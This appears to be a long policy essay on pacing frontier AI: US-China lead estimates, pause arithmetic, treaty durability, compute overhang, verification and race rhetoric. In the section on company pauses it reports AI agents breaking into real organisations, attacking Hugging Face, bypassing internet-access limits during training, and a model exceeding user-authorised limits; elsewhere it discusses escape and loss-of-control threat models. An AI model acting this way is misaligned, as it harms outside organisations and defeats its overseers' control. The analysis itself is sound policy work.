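In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". If the careful company wins more business, its competitors have to copy its precautions.

For this to work, buyers must notice safety and be willing to pay for it. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a test by Bloomberg Businessweek in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but building one cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Ben Cera, founder of the start-up Polsia, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of the work to a Chinese model, although he would use Anthropic if price did not matter. A buyer like Cera can compare prices and see whether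 the site works, but he cannot see whether a model would hide its mistakes from its makers, so he cannot reward the company that checked.

Insurers and courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers never notice, but only up to what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $20 billion by releasing a model with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times the gain. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, and the release looks profitable. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller accidents, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion, and after a large enough disaster there might be nobody left to sue. Lawsuits can also discourage caution, as in the September case accusing four AI companies of cheating subscribers by agreeing to slow down.

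### If each country regulates at home

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that technology develops in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes what is profitable. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, so he does not want its chief executive deciding how fast the industry should go. A law would bind every company in the country, so none would be at a disadvantage to a domestic competitor by obeying it.

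The physicist Max Tegmark goes further and argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that national laws could be enough. He proposes that each country allow any AI tool that meets its safety standards, as it does with drugs and aircraft. AGI would not meet them until somebody showed how to control it. The standards would apply to building AI systems as well as selling them, because a model could escape during development. Tegmark thinks no international agreement is necessary, because neither Washington nor the Chinese Communist Party would gain if a company in its own country built a system that overthrew it.

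China already regulates its AI industry heavily. Graylin says that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release and that sensible American rules on safety and security would not slow the United States down. That is probably true of light rules, but rules strict enough to stop a dangerous training run would slow it down. A review before release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

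National laws also have to pass in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. Tegmark's argument also depends on governments believing that AI is dangerous. President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay by calling fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

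A law that binds only American companies may also leave the United States less prepared for foreign models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), a security researcher worries that restricting access to the best American systems would leave defenders less able to anticipate what Chinese models will soon do. The head of an AI security company replies that China lacks the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. The harm from a domestic slowdown therefore depends on how far behind China is.

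### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and must stop building more capable systems for *d* months to do safety work. If the rival continues at the same speed, the leader ends the pause *L* − *d* months ahead, so it keeps first place only if *d* is at most *L*. If the leader halves its speed instead of stopping, it loses half a month of its lead for every month it works at that speed.

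80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American lead at about six and a half months, because China's best models score about as well as American models did that long ago. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Graylin gives the lowest estimate, two to three months.

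| Estimated American lead | Lead left after a 3-month pause | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graylin: 2 to 3 months | 0, or 1 month behind | 3 to 4 months behind | 9 to 10 months behind |
| 80,000 Hours: 6.5 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months | 5.5 months behind |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023: 7 months | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months behind |
| CAISI: 8 months | 5 months | 2 months | 4 months behind |

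Most of these estimates would let the United States pause once for six months without losing its lead, but none would allow a year. The time needed for safety work is far less certain than the size of the lead. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express, hopes that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". Barnett and Scher think that learning to build superintelligence safely could take decades. If either is right, the US lead alone is too short, which helps explain why Amodei also wants to widen it and eventually negotiate with China.

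The calculation is too pessimistic if China's progress depends on America's. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power would by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap, so blocking it completely might double the remaining lead. A pause would also leave them fewer new American models to copy. If they advanced at half speed while the Americans stood still, a lead of 6.5 months would allow a pause of 13 months. Nobody has measured how much they would slow, which matters as much as the size of the lead.

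### Why the estimates of the gap differ

Some reports describe the gap as a percentage. In April Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gave the figure from Stanford University's AI Index as 2.7 percent. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. Heffernan reports that the best American model had 1,503 points in March and the best Chinese model 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage gap depends on where the scale starts, so adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink it to 1.6 percent without changing any votes. Neither number gives the delay in months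 that the arithmetic requires.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the choice of tests. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but only 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. El Financiero says that K3 almost equalled Anthropic's most advanced model, but a joint American and British assessment, which Heffernan cites, found it significantly weaker than the latest American models at cyber tasks. CAISI's tests likewise put DeepSeek V4 Pro lower than DeepSeek's own report did.

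Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models can vary even within a single index. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.6. The first American models to reach that level came out in April 2025, seven and a half months earlier. OpenAI had announced one of them, o3, in December 2024, and the gap is more than 11 months if counted from then. Epoch AI also gives a range of plausible scores for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 141.0 to 147.2. The gap is under five months at the top of that range, where the American match is Grok 4 from July 2025, and at least ten months at the bottom.

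Epoch AI separately estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This estimate compares two ways of releasing models, but it is easily mistaken for the gap between China and the United States because most leading Chinese models are open. All of these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so they probably understate the lead of whichever side keeps more of its work private.

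The gap may be growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lead would allow a longer pause than a 6.5-month lead, but not a year-long one.

### Would the leader spend its lead?

A country far enough ahead in AI to slow down safely might still refuse to. Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace themselves. Qian quotes this in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but none had a clear answer. If the lead that feels safe grows along with the actual lead, the leading country will never use its lead to slow down.

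Qian thinks fear of China persists despite the evidence because people respond to each measurement by pointing to another Chinese strength. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Prominent researchers have returned to China, yet of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. These are good answers to the claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but they don't show that a lead of six or seven months is enough for the safety work.

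The New Indian Express finds a tension in Amodei's plan, which asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Its writer compares this with Subversion, the outcome in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In the writer's reading, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a disaster more, and cutting off its chips does not increase that fear.

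A company can pause for much less time than a country without losing its lead, because its nearest competitor is often in the same city. Graylin cites data from Cursor, a coding tool, showing that its users' favourite model changed nearly every month in 2025. A company with a lead of about a month would fall well behind if it paused for six months and its competitors did not.

### What companies did alone in 2026

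Anthropic's safety policy now contains a version of the lead condition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a revision in February dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence that a company which takes the danger seriously will not promise to fall behind alone, but weaker evidence of what it would do in an emergency. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it later halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

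OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then promised to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This went much further than the August pause because it also covered running finished models that can operate other software.

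These pauses show that companies will stop without a treaty or a law. The August pauses lasted only weeks, so a company with almost any lead could have paused that long without losing it. The two companies also paused at close to the same time, which gave neither much chance to gain on the other. Each pause followed a visible security failure that the company had its own reasons to fix. None of the pauses shows whether a company would take the harder step of stopping for many months because of a danger that has not yet caused any damage.

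OpenAI also gave up a product. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve the model as well as a safety one. It also gave up less than it seems, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. And shelving a release does not stop a developer from using the model for research, where *AI 2027* locates the greatest danger.

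Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagrees with Amodei about what companies can do alone. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited his own company's delay while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Anthropic has since moved towards compulsory rules. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them, which suggests that he does not expect voluntary steps to be enough.

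### One project or a coalition of democracies

A country could also try to get so far ahead that no rival can pressure it to rush. Barnett and Scher's US National Project is one version of this. In an earlier essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies instead, an approach sometimes called the "entente" strategy. As Tegmark quotes it, the coalition would scale up quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries saw no point in competing. Anthropic still holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and should protect their advantage in computing power. The allies would cooperate closely with one another but not with China.

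Barnett and Scher list seven things that such a project must do: stay ahead, keep its models away from terrorists, avoid war, overcome limits on hardware and software, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone from using that advantage to seize power. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be only 48 percent. The chances are surely not independent, since a long lead would make most of the seven easier, but much would still have to go well after the project had won the race.

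Tegmark objects that nobody wins, because if the coalition speeds up, China will too, and both will cut corners. He calls this a "suicide race" because researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Stefan Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) adds that an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances might also be too powerful for the United States to control. China has already reacted with suspicion to a milder plan, Amodei's September proposal. The state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

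According to one reader's comment on Tegmark's essay, the main disagreement is about how likely loss of control is compared with permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose racing carries a 20 percent chance of losing control of AI, holding back carries a 50 percent chance of lasting dictatorship, and there are no other dangers. Racing is then better unless losing control is more than 2.5 times as bad as dictatorship. Tegmark would put the chance of losing control far higher. At 90 percent, racing makes sense only if losing control is at most slightly more than half as bad as dictatorship, which hardly anyone who expects it to kill everybody would accept.

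### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has little reason to race for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage its project. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage or a missile strike could halt work at a data centre almost at once, and that no country can currently prevent such an attack.

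The projects must also stay visible to rivals, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express puts it. A government that cannot tell them apart may strike too late, or start a war by striking a harmless target. Sabotage can also only delay a dangerous system, and somebody still has to use that time to work out how to make one safe.

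### Do these routes only buy time?

Those who favour a treaty argue that AI can be made safe only if companies in every country are careful. 80,000 Hours tells readers to expect Chinese AI to pose the same dangers as the most powerful American AI about six months later. Even if every American company became perfectly careful, the danger would therefore only be delayed by about six months unless Chinese companies were equally careful. Barnett and Scher conclude that only a worldwide halt keeps the risk acceptable.

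A delay can still be very valuable if it produces safety methods that rivals want to use. A Chinese company gains nothing from losing control of its own AI, so it has reason to adopt any inexpensive method that prevents this, whoever invented it. American companies would have to publish the method, and it would have to work on Chinese models without slowing them much. In that case, using a lead to work on safety lowers the safety tax for everyone without requiring governments to trust each other.

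Tegmark's broader reply is that most dangerous products became safer without treaties. Countries set standards for drugs, aircraft and food to protect their own people, and their regulators later consulted each other and harmonised the rules. Such standards can be strict, and he gives the accepted failure rate of a jet engine as below 0.0001 percent per hour and the accepted risk of a reactor meltdown as below 0.0001 percent per year. He wants AGI developers to give similar numbers before they are allowed to proceed.

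Aviation doesn't quite fit his argument, because states have coordinated its safety rules under a treaty, the Chicago Convention, since 1944. Regulators also based their numbers on many crashes and failed trials, while a loss of control over superintelligence might allow no second attempt. Most importantly, a country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients. Governments turned to treaties for some dangers that crossed borders, such as fallout from nuclear tests, but the 1963 test ban covered only explosions that other countries could detect from a distance. National standards could handle a hospital's faulty AI as they do a faulty drug, but they wouldn't protect a country from an AI that had escaped its makers' control elsewhere.

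## How can a cooperative future end badly?

National rules cannot protect a country from an AI that escapes its makers in another country, which is a strong reason to want an international agreement. But governments may abandon an agreement and leave the world worse off than before they signed it. They may also keep it and still face disaster if its terms were too weak.

### How long do agreements last?

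Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the partners in Plan A, the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, should finish within a decade or two, partly because of how long past arms control agreements have lasted. The START and New START treaties on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades between them, he writes, while the nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years".

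| Agreement | Took effect | Held for | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | 1988 | 31 years | The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 1994 | 15 years | It reached its planned end |
| New START | 2011 | 12 years | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016 | Just over 2 years | The United States left |

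New START was a "hollow shell" for its last three years, according to the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank. PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Donald Trump would not commit. The treaty's expiry removed the last caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals. *Beyond New START*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that it ended the monitoring that had helped each side avoid assuming the worst about the other.

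The war in Ukraine undid New START, and a new president undid the Iran deal. A quarrel over Taiwan could likewise end an AI agreement. So could a new American president, since Plan A takes 11 years to reach superintelligence, a period that includes at least two presidential elections. A lapse would also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. In the 14 months between START and New START, neither the United States nor Russia had time to build many missiles or submarines, but AI developers could get much further in that time.

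Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent annually. The chance of such a failure would then be 28 percent within five years, 51 percent within Plan A's 11 years, and 96 percent within 50 years. The annual risk may instead fall over time, since governments get used to treaties that survive their early years, or rise, since cheaper computing makes an AI agreement harder to check.

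Friedman thinks monitoring can show whether a state has broken its promises but gives the state no reason to keep them once the balance of power has shifted. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and add withdrawal periods and national laws that survive a change of leader. Such an agreement should break less easily, but it would restrain very little in its first few years, which are the most important if superintelligence is close.

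### What builds up during a slowdown

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would make its own collapse more dangerous. The deal holds back AI software from about 2030 while the number of chips keeps growing, which creates an overhang of unused capacity. If the deal broke down, developers could use all that capacity at once for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

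Davidson expects total computing power to grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He applies the AI Futures Project's estimate that every tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster.

| Deal breaks down in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time needed if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
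| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | A day or less |

The last row extrapolates the fivefold rule across four tenfold increases, and it assumes that physical experiments and other steps slower than computing don't delay the process. Even without that row, the one for 2033 is alarming. In the deal's favour, a race that resumed in 2033 would start after several more years of alignment research.

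According to thezvi, the AI Futures Project answers Davidson partly with mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country builds its new data centres where its rival can destroy them. On Davidson's figures, the destruction would have to be almost complete. If the deal failed in 2040 and 90 percent of the world's chips were lost, the remaining chips would still have 1,000 times the computing power of 2030, and the intelligence explosion would run 125 times faster than in 2030. If 99 percent were lost, it would still run 25 times faster.

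The threat of destruction discourages a deliberate breach because, as Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out, a government that defects destroys the advantage it was after. A false alarm is more worrying. Nuclear missiles on submarines survive a first strike, so a government that fears an attack can wait. Data centres within a rival's reach would not survive one, and Friedman thinks this would tempt each side to strike or seize first.

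A different agreement would keep the chips from piling up. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader proposes that China, the United States and its allies destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print the most advanced ones. He estimates that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a broken deal. China's experience gives the estimate some support. Another reader cites a Reuters report on a Chinese effort to build such a machine, which began around 2019. A team including former engineers of ASML, the Dutch maker of those machines, completed a prototype in 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip.

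In its reply, the AI Futures Project calls the idea "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", with some uncertainty. The cost would be enormous, since other industries use advanced chips too. The proposer expects a huge stock market crash, though he guesses that announcing Plan A alone would cause one 30 to 50 percent as large. Hidden chips would also matter more if most other chips had been destroyed.

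### Cheating, hidden and in plain sight

One branch of *AI 2040* follows a secret Chinese project with computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the project has a two-hundredth of the research total. When a reader asked why the project would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when an open race was only a year or so away from it, the team answered that computing power is a key driver of progress. By the rule Davidson uses, a two-hundredth of the computing power would turn one year of work into about 40. The team's estimate of roughly 14 years is shorter, presumably because the project can read the research that Plan A makes everyone else publish.

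Another reader would ban publication, restrict advanced research to people with security clearance, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A reply pointed out that if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, both governments would know the method, and each could use it without the other knowing. The team also objected that limits on what researchers may say would leave the public less able to judge the risks.

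The same discovery would undermine Plan A. Alexander warns that once people can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement can be checked, because anyone might be hiding a few machines. In a discussion of thezvi's review, one commenter answers that sudden breakthroughs needing so little computing power have been rare. If that is right, such a breakthrough is unlikely in any single year, but more likely over several decades.

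Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to break the rules, knowing that American courts will make American companies obey them. They are guessing at China's intentions, but the difference in enforcement is real, and there is a precedent for such cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Inspections are the obvious remedy, but they would expose some of each side's secrets, and some of the inspection devices that Plan A relies on do not exist yet.

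An agreement can also erode even if no one hides anything. The reader who wants to destroy the chip factories imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training method. Its model seems slightly cleverer, though the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined to protect the fish near an ocean data centre. By the time the two countries' regulators have spoken, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no president wants a crisis over a score on one test. The reader doubts that such regulation could slow progress in algorithms by more than a factor of two. He trusts governments far more to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

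### When everyone approves the same mistake

Plan A could go wrong even if nobody cheated. Companies must present safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use. If a safety case contains an error that nobody notices, every country may deploy the flawed system at the same time. In *AI 2027*, for example, both countries hand control to the same AI after monitors have confirmed only which AI is running.

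An agreement can make such errors more or less likely, depending on how the partners review each other's work. Suppose Alder and Birch each have a method for making AI safe, and each method has a 20 percent chance of a hidden fatal flaw.

| Arrangement | Chance that a flawed system goes into use |
|---|---|
| Each uses its own method and releases its own system | 36% |
| Both adopt the same method | 20% |
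| Each system needs both methods, which fail independently | 4% |

If a single failure anywhere is fatal, sharing one method is safer than using two separately. Requiring every system to pass both is much safer still, but only if the methods really differ. Plan A makes that harder in one respect, because researchers who have read the same published papers may overlook the same things, and AIs trained in similar ways may share the flaws they are supposed to catch in one another. Requiring two independent reviews would also block more safe systems and prolong the slowdown. If each reviewer wrongly rejected one safe system in five, together they would reject 36 percent of them.

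Several readers doubt that Plan A's safety cases would hold. One thinks control can work only if we return to AI that predates models that reason at length. The team replies that if containment fails for expert-level AIs, governments should stop at a lower level of capability, and that if alignment takes more than a couple of years, the plan would be extended. Extending it would leave more years in which the agreement might collapse.

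Some errors would go undetected by any test because nobody knows the right answer. Plan A's rules for the distant future ban torture, which superintelligent AIs are expected to help define. A reader asked how the AIs had become good at philosophy, since being clever might not be enough. The team agreed that it might not be, and wished it had thought about this more carefully.

### Who runs the agreement?

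Inspectors can track a few licensed companies more easily than hundreds, so a strict agreement tends to protect existing companies. If no company may build a better model than its rivals, companies have to compete on price or service, and they may prefer to form a cartel and fix prices or limit sales together. Cartels usually fall apart because members cheat in secret. A safety agreement would make cheating harder, since monitoring of each company's chip use could also show whether it was selling more than its share.

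According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Plan A would counter concentrated power by spreading AI among many companies and countries. This would also weaken a cartel, but it would give inspectors more sites to watch and thieves more places to steal from.

Among countries, the United States and China would be in charge. Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who accept the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how long an arrangement like this can last. It recognised five nuclear powers, which promised to work towards disarmament. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and all five still have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably did limit the spread of the bomb, but India and Pakistan refused to join, North Korea left, and all three built nuclear weapons.

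Sharing AI between countries also does little for the people inside them. Friedman notes that AI could further concentrate power in China's party-state even if no country dominated the world. Giving other countries real votes would make lasting rule by a few less likely, and so would having the agreement expire unless its members renew it. But decisions would be slower, and the agreement could lapse at each renewal date, as New START did.

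Racing could concentrate power more severely than cooperation, since a country that won a decisive strategic advantage would not have to share it with a partner. Barnett and Scher's ratings for lock-in also suggest this.

### Losing influence without a villain

People could lose control of their future without anyone taking it from them, a danger that Jan Kulveit and colleagues named gradual disempowerment in 2025. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over the work, they need people less and have less reason to serve them. A company that replaces its staff with AI cuts its costs, and a ministry that follows an AI's advice may govern better. Each step is reasonable, but together they could lead to a loss of control that no one planned.

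In Plan A, this process is far advanced before superintelligence arrives. AIs match the best human experts by 2035, and most people live partly on government payments. One reader asks whether the government could stop paying. People who live on payments cannot strike as badly treated workers can, so they have only their votes. Alexander expects elected leaders to go on making policy after AIs take charge of critical systems in 2040, and he hopes that AI forecasters will help voters choose well. But voters who always followed the forecasters would not really be choosing.

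A race carries the same danger and leaves people less time to adapt. A cooperative slowdown gives institutions more time, but a long period with expert-level AI also gives people longer to become dependent on it. One reader would stop much earlier, keep general AI at its 2026 level, and let it spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years, with exceptions for narrow uses such as drug development. An agreement could instead reserve some decisions for people. Inspectors would then have to check how offices, courts and armies make decisions, which is much harder than counting chips. A country that broke the rule would also be more efficient than those that kept it, so each would need to trust the others to comply.

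### What waiting costs

A slowdown harms everyone who dies of a disease that a more capable AI would have cured. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would result in the deaths of about 0.75 percent of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

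Plan A delays superintelligence by about nine years compared with a race. On this reckoning, the delay is worthwhile only if it makes humanity at least about 7 percentage points safer. By Eli Lifland's estimates, a takeover by misaligned AI is 47 points less likely under Plan A than in a race, and 32 points less likely than under Plan C, in which the leading company spends part of its lead on safety. If every takeover killed everyone, the delay would clearly be worthwhile against either alternative.

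The calculation overstates how many lives delay would lose, since no AI could prevent every death at once, and leaves out future generations, whose existence also depends on avoiding extinction. Alexander adds that a longer wait gives more time for nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the release of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. He thinks the danger from AI falls with delay while these other dangers add up, so the best delay lasts decades at most.

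Waiting does less harm if people can use AI in the meantime. Plan A allows expert-level AIs to do medical research, and Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035. A complete shutdown would mean giving up those cures unless medical AI were exempt. Exemptions would make verification harder, because medical AI can run on the same chips as other AI. Alexander warns that someone could also turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a biological weapon. Under Plan A, countries therefore confine rapid AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

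### Which dangers come from agreeing, and which from slowing?

Alder and Birch can slow down without an agreement or agree without slowing down, and the dangers differ accordingly.

| Danger | Both race | Alder slows alone | Both exchange testers at full speed | Both slow by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | No | No | Yes, with little effect | Yes |
| Overhang | No | Slight | No | Yes, if chips pile up |
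| Secret cheating | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error approved by both | No, but each may err alone | No, but each may err alone | Possible | Yes |
| Cartel | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Yes |
| Lasting rule by a few | Yes, by the winner | Yes, by the winner | Yes, by the winner | Yes, by the partners |
| Gradual loss of influence | Yes, quickly | Yes, quickly | Yes, quickly | Yes, more slowly |
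| Delayed benefits | No | Slight | No | Yes |

Breakdown, cheating and cartels can happen only if there is an agreement, while overhang and delayed benefits result from slowing down. Racing also carries the two dangers that concern who ends up with power, and it risks producing a rushed system that nobody has properly checked, which restraint is meant to prevent.

A remedy for one danger often makes another worse. Destroying chip factories prevents an overhang, but it gives a secret project with a few hundred thousand chips a better chance of overtaking everyone else. Publishing research helps new companies compete with the old ones, but it also helps the secret project. If a second review takes three more years and the agreement has a 6 percent risk of failing each year, there is about an 18 percent chance that it fails before the review ends. The second review would still be worthwhile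 if the first was likely to miss something fatal.

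## Does talk of a race make a race more likely?

Some researchers think that constant talk of an AI race makes governments less willing to sign agreements. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of describing AI development as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. They warn of corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and look for ways to describe AI that would encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He calls the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", as quoted in Transformer, partly because the idea could lead to such a race.

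The argument is that when companies and officials talk of a race, each government comes to expect the other to hurry. Safety rules then look like a handicap, so governments weaken them. Developers hurry, and each side takes the other's haste as proof that it was right to expect a race.

Whether talk can have this effect depends on the game the rivals are playing. In the stag hunt, Alder holds back only if it thinks Birch is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose it puts that chance at 60 percent, until a year of speeches about Birch's ambitions lowers it to 40. Holding back is then worth 1.2 to Alder and racing 1.4, so Alder races. Birch responds by racing too, which makes the speeches true, although they were wrong about Birch at first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would change nothing, because Alder would have raced anyway. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, talk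 could change what the two firms do only at the middling levels of danger where both racing and pacing are equilibria.

### Who told Washington about a race?

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, according to Transformer, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon found uses for the fear. These examples come from Transformer's history:

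| Year | Who | The warning | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to intelligence officials | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, to the Senate | Limits on uses such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones | Fewer restrictions |
| 2024 | A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
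| 2025 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, in a newspaper advertisement | "America Must Win the AI War" | Support for his five-point plan |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising on the AI Action Plan | More than 30 mentions of China | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

One official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Scale AI and the software company Palantir both warned of China while asking the Pentagon to spend more on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings and the contracts are on record, but the link between them is an inference, since the military might have bought the same software without the warnings.

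People also use the race argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites China when it asks for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, talk of a race helps speakers win support for the policies they already wanted, whatever those policies are.

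The best-documented example of race talk influencing policy is the export controls. In 2021 a government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition and asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, a handful of officials did the key work, one of whom had worked for the commission.

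Transformer's history is detailed, but it is not independent of the argument it supports, because its author is writing a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The publication also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded some of the research groups the history describes.

### When safety rules look like a handicap

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that links race talk to weaker rules. This is the view that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any safety rule could. Abiri sets aside whether "arms race" is a good metaphor and asks whether dropping the rules would make a country safer even if it were in a race.

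For that to work, a country's lead would have to last, the rules would have to slow its companies a good deal, and the extra speed would have to add more security than dropping the safeguards would take away. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, and that companies report working faster under clear rules. He argues that without safeguards, hackers and makers of biological weapons gain as much as the country that dropped the safeguards.

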